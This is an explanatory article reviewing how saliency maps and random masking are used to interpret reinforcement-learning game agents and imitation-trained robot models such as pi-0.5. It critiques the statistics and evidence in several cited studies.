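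The researchers also surveyed 31 students, who watched videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. With the maps, 67.7% correctly said the overfit agent relied mainly on the hint pixels.

Eleven students picked the control agent before seeing the maps, and 18 picked it afterwards. If seven students switched to the control agent and none switched away, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.02). If ten switched to it and three switched away, the evidence would be weaker (p ≈ 0.09). The published percentages don't show how many students switched each way. All the students also watched the videos without maps first, so some of the change may come from watching the same agents twice.

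The maps also helped find faults. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors they had cleared but not to the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that an agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it. The maps didn't prove that the missing penalty caused the bad play.

### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use such maps. In 11 of the 90 papers they searched, they found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, the researchers treated the salient area as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three claims came with further experiments.

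In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues noticed that while the agent was lining up its winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beats this particular opponent, but they didn't test this. They may be right, but the agent has a memory, so it may rely on the ball even when the map doesn't highlight it. Starting the ball from an unusual position would test the explanation much more directly.

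One of the three tested claims took little extra work to check. Maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it had memorized positions along its route. Its developers added one pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent did not collect the pellet and continued with the moves it had learned.

Some claims are hard to test as written. Atrey and colleagues quote a claim that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, mistakes a diver for an enemy and shoots at it. They ask what observation could show that an agent had not "misunderstood" something. A more specific version of the claim can be tested. If the agent treats divers as enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should hardly change what the agent does.

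Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in a form that includes a prediction of this kind: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behavior. For the tunnel, the claim would be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and as a result it moves the paddle to send the ball there.

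### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues tested such claims by changing the state of the game rather than editing the image. They used Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. After each change, the game draws a new frame, so the agent sees an image the game could produce, unlike one with a gray or blurred patch.

When the bricks in Breakout were shifted sideways, the tunnel stayed intact but changed position. An agent that aims at tunnels should respond to the tunnel wherever it is, so the saliency should move with it. Instead, the saliency around the tunnel became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained this, but the saliency still didn't follow the tunnel when the ball and paddle were also moved to the far left. Mirroring the ball, paddle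 and bricks together didn't produce a mirrored map either.

This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it doesn't show that the maps were wrong. A network that had only dug tunnels on one side might respond weakly to a tunnel on the other, and a faithful map would be pale there. The experiment also measured saliency rather than behavior, so recording where the agent sent the ball after the move would have been a stronger test of aiming.

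### The score display and the nearest enemy

The other two case studies used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. In maps of an Amidar agent, the score display was often as salient as the player's figure. The agent may have used the score to tell where it was in a familiar sequence of moves.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers every few steps, fixed it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died earlier. The saliency of the score display stayed close to its normal pattern in every case.

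Changing the digits made the agent play worse, so it clearly did depend on the display, as the map indicated. But the map could not show which changes would harm play or by how much, because similar maps accompanied quite different results.

For object saliency, which removes one object at a time, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of the four correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table shows three as significant. The correlations are weak either way, and part of them may come from how the researchers handled early deaths. After a death, they set the saliency to zero and held the reward constant, so both would differ from the original game at the same time.

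The last claim was that enemies are more salient when close to the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, object saliency showed no consistent relationship with distance. Moving the enemies closer or farther had almost no effect on their saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

The results for the blur-based maps are less clear-cut than the paper's summary suggests. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and salience from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one still showed a significant effect (−0.13), and it was also the enemy with the most data. Distance may therefore have a small effect, but it is far too weak to support the explanation a person would naturally give after watching a few frames.

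Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behavior, not for explaining it. Their experiments cover three claims about two games and one type of agent, and none of the maps came from random masking. But the problem they found arises when people interpret a map in terms of concepts. RISE would have the same problem, since averaging over many random masks still produces a map of pixels.

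### Prediction, behavior and performance

Even a well-tested claim about a feature's effect may not explain what an agent does. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show that the same feature can have different effects on what an agent predicts, what it does and how well it performs. They use "feature" to mean one number in the description of a state, such as a coordinate, and compute a separate set of Shapley values for each of the three effects.

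Their simplest example has four squares in two rows, and each square is described by its x and y coordinates. The best move is always north. Going north has a Q-value of 8 from the lower row (y = 1) and 9 from the upper row (y = 2). With both coordinates hidden, the average prediction is 8.5. If the agent is in the lower row, revealing y lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not x is already known. The Shapley value of y for the prediction is therefore −0.5. But the agent goes north whichever coordinates it can see, so its actual return is always 8, and y contributes nothing to its performance.

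A region can also matter to an agent's performance without showing up in a saliency map of its value estimate. When two perfect players play tic-tac-toe, every position they reach leads to a draw, so the value estimate is always 0 and the map gives every square a score of 0. But if the opponent has two marks in a row, the agent still needs to see them to block the third.

To measure performance, Beechey and colleagues hide some features, work out how the agent would then act, and calculate the return it would collect. The local version hides the features only in the state being explained, while the global version hides them in every state.

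In a taxi game, knowing the destination made the agent perform worse when it still had to pick up the passenger. If it didn't also know where the passenger was, knowing the destination made it more likely to drive the wrong way. In another small grid, one coordinate raised the probability of the best action more than the other did, but the two contributed equally to performance. The first coordinate had also raised the probability of the worst action, which a map for the best action alone would not show.

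### What the agent would do without the feature

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the example of a self-driving car at a junction to distinguish between influences on behavior, outcomes and predictions. A road sign gives the direction and distance to the destination, and the car follows the direction and turns right. A left turn would lead to a route of the same length, so the direction on the sign affects the car's behavior at this junction but not the length of its trip. The distance may affect neither, but it can still help an observer predict how long the trip will take.

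The score for behavior also depends on what the car would do if part of the sign were missing. Beechey and colleagues compare two possibilities, which they call agents A and B:

| Visible on the sign | Probability that A turns right | Probability that B turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both agents do the same thing when they can read the whole sign. For A, the direction has a Shapley value of 0.5 and the distance has a value of 0. For B, each has a value of 0.25. With only two features, D at p = 0.5 equals the Shapley value, so random masking would give the same scores. Systematic occlusion would also give the same scores for A, but for B it would give both features a score of 0, because either one is enough on its own.

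In image masking, the replacement value serves as this assumption about missing information. Beechey and colleagues average the agent's action probabilities over all states that match the visible features, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. This avoids artificial replacement values. On average, no other policy that sees only those features is closer to the original policy in squared error.

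The agent then never has to respond to an impossible state. But this requires knowing which states the agent visits and how often, and measuring performance also requires running the environment. The largest example in the 2023 paper is a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states. For a camera image with thousands of pixels, Beechey and colleagues suggest scoring groups of features, which would be closer to masking cells on a grid.

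### Robots that learned by imitation

Researchers have recently applied masking to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the jar", and produce movements for a robot. Many of these models are trained to imitate the actions in recorded demonstrations. Such a model has no reward to predict and usually provides no Q-values, so the natural output to explain is the action.

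Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, applied random masking to one of these models, pi-0.5. They blur random parts of the images, run the model, and measure the squared distance between the new action and the action for the complete images. If a* is the original action and a_k the action under mask k, the score of region i is:

S(i) = (1 / ((1 − p) · N)) · Σ ‖a_k − a*‖² · (1 − M_k(i))

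This score averages the disturbance over masks that hide a region, whereas RISE averages the output over masks that keep it. In both methods, an irrelevant region scores the average over all masks, not zero.

The study uses 100 masks (N = 100) and sets p to 0.3. It calls p both the "keep probability" and the "mask ratio", so it isn't clear whether the masks hide 70% or 30% of each image. Running all 100 masks for one moment in a task took 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for a single run of the model.

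A hundred masks is very few. Under the rule of thumb for additive models, two independent maps made with 100 masks each would have a correlation of about 0.67 on a 7-by-7 grid. Pi-0.5 divides each of its three camera images into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, and masking each of these 768 patches separately would lower the correlation to about 0.12.

The fixed divisor adds to the noise. Even if every mask disturbed the action equally, scores from 100 masks would vary by about 7% if each mask hides 70% of the image, or 15% if each hides 30%. Zhang and colleagues prefer the fixed divisor because they say dividing by the number of masks that actually hid the region would introduce bias. For independently drawn masks, it wouldn't, as long as at least one mask hides the region, and the chance that none of the 100 does is far below one in a trillion.

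### Does the score predict success on new tasks?

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a robot that reacts to irrelevant parts of the scene also performs badly on unfamiliar tasks. Their simulator labels every pixel as belonging to the robot, to the objects and surfaces needed for the task, or to something irrelevant, such as a wall or a reflection. They calculated how much of the most salient 10% of each map was irrelevant.

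They then compared this share with the robot's success rate on 41 tasks, 18 of which it had been trained on. They ran 25 trials of each task with each of five random seeds. The correlation was −0.77, so the robot tended to fail more often on tasks in which it reacted more to irrelevant regions.

That correlation is strong, but its size overstates the evidence for prediction. Zhang and colleagues tried five cutoffs from 1% to 20%, and −0.77 is the strongest result, although they say the correlation was only slightly weaker at 1% and 20%. The 205 data points come from only 41 tasks. More importantly, the robot succeeded in 59% of trials on the trained tasks, 29% on new tasks with some similar objects or actions, and 17% on completely new ones. Any measure that is higher on unfamiliar tasks would correlate negatively with success, even if it didn't distinguish the unfamiliar tasks the robot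 would fail from those it would complete. Correlations within each group would help show whether this measure does.

The type of task could also produce the correlation. Small objects take up less of the image, which leaves more irrelevant area that can receive noisy scores, and they are probably harder to grasp. A direct test would be to change the background and check whether the robot's success rate falls more in tasks with a high irrelevant share than in tasks with a low one.

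In another experiment, the researchers did change the irrelevant regions, but they measured how closely the change in the map correlated with the change in the action. The correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for three kinds of change, higher than for maps based on the model's attention. This isn't surprising, since the masking score is calculated from changes in the action. The result supports the claim that the regions affect the output, but it doesn't show that they affect success.

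### When the same image gives different actions

Pi-0.5 generates its actions by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a sequence of movements. Unless the program fixes the random numbers, the same images can lead to slightly different actions. The derivation by Zhang and colleagues doesn't account for this variation because it treats the action as fully determined by the masked images.

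Random variation in an agent's actions between runs raises the average squared distance as well as adding scatter. Suppose the action is a single number with a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs. The average squared distance between two runs on identical images is then 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Hiding a region that has no effect also gives 0.02, and hiding one that shifts the action by 0.1 gives only 0.03. Using more masks would not remove this background of 0.02.

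One remedy is to use the same random seed for every query. If the randomness simply adds to the action, the irrelevant region then scores 0 and the relevant one 0.01. A user who can't control the seed can instead run each image several times and average the actions before comparing them. With 20 runs per image, the irrelevant region would score 0.001 and the relevant one 0.011.

Neither fixing the random seed nor averaging the actions is enough when a policy chooses between clearly different plans. A robot might pass an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability. With one fixed seed, hiding a shadow could switch it from left to right even though the probabilities are still equal, which would make the shadow look very important. Averaging the actions would be worse, because the average of left and right goes straight into the obstacle. It makes more sense to repeat the map with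 several seeds, or to explain the probability of going left. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score assumes one dominant way of doing the task.

### Hiding an object for a whole task

The size of a change in one action can be a poor guide to whether the robot succeeds. If hiding a cup shifts each movement by one millimeter in the same direction, the gripper is ten centimeters away from the cup after 100 steps. Hiding a shadow might instead jolt the arm by a centimeter once, an error the robot could correct from the next image.

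In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid chosen parts of the scene while a robot carried out simulated tasks, and measured how far the success rate fell. They filled the hidden area with background, black or a mosaic. With the background fill, hiding the target object lowered the success rate of pi-0.5 by 76 percentage points on average. Hiding the target lowered the success rate of OpenVLA, an older model, by 48 points, while hiding the robot lowered it by 69.

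Pi-0.5 also did much worse when the researchers hid the gripper or the whole robot, but not nearly as badly when they hid all of the robot except the gripper. A single-frame saliency map could have suggested that the gripper matters, but it couldn't have shown how hiding the gripper affects the robot's performance.

The result should be interpreted with caution because the robot sees an altered image at every step. Hiding the background also lowered every model's average success rate. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use the layout of the scene, but the strangeness of the images could explain part of the drop. Hiding an irrelevant object of the same size as the target would be a useful control.

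Changing the instruction while keeping the image the same helps test whether a model uses a concept. Shi and colleagues named a different object in the instruction. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan" reduced the success rate from 75% to 30%, but other changes had little effect. They conclude that the robot often sticks to the task the scene suggests. A saliency map that highlights the moka pot therefore doesn't show that the robot has connected it with the words "moka pot".

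### Random masking over time

Hiding an object for the whole task doesn't show when the robot needs it. A researcher could divide the task into phases and hide each object in one phase at a time. With three objects and four phases, there are 12 combinations to test, plus a run with nothing hidden.

Success is a noisy output because each run gives only a yes or a no, and this noise favors random masking. With 400 runs, testing the combinations one at a time leaves about 31 runs for each, so the standard error of each measured drop can be as high as 13 percentage points. If each run instead hides a random half of the combinations, all 400 runs count toward every score, and the standard error is at most 5 points.

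However, hiding half of the combinations might make the robot fail every time, leaving nothing to measure. With a keep probability of 0.9, the standard error rises to at most about 8 points, which is still better than testing one combination at a time. Shi and colleagues hid chosen objects and Zhang and colleagues drew random masks, but neither study combined random masks with success rates.

R2RISE uses random masking to explain how an imitation-trained agent's performance depends on its training data. It hides random frames of the demonstrations, retrains the agent on the remaining frames, and measures the new agent's return. A frame gets a high score if agents trained with it tend to do well. The resulting map shows which moments of the demonstrations were useful to learn from, not what the trained agent looks at.

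This requires the demonstrations and the ability to retrain the model, which is much more than black-box access. Testing each mask also requires a complete training run. Zhang and colleagues took about two hours to fine-tune pi-0.5 on one graphics card, so testing 1,000 masks would take about 83 days.

Neighboring frames cause a further problem because they are nearly identical. If any one of six frames is enough for the agent to learn a movement, each has a D of only about 3% of the full effect at p = 0.5. Retraining usually involves randomness, which could easily hide an effect that small. Hiding blocks of consecutive frames together would make the effect easier to detect, but it would show less precisely which moment mattered.
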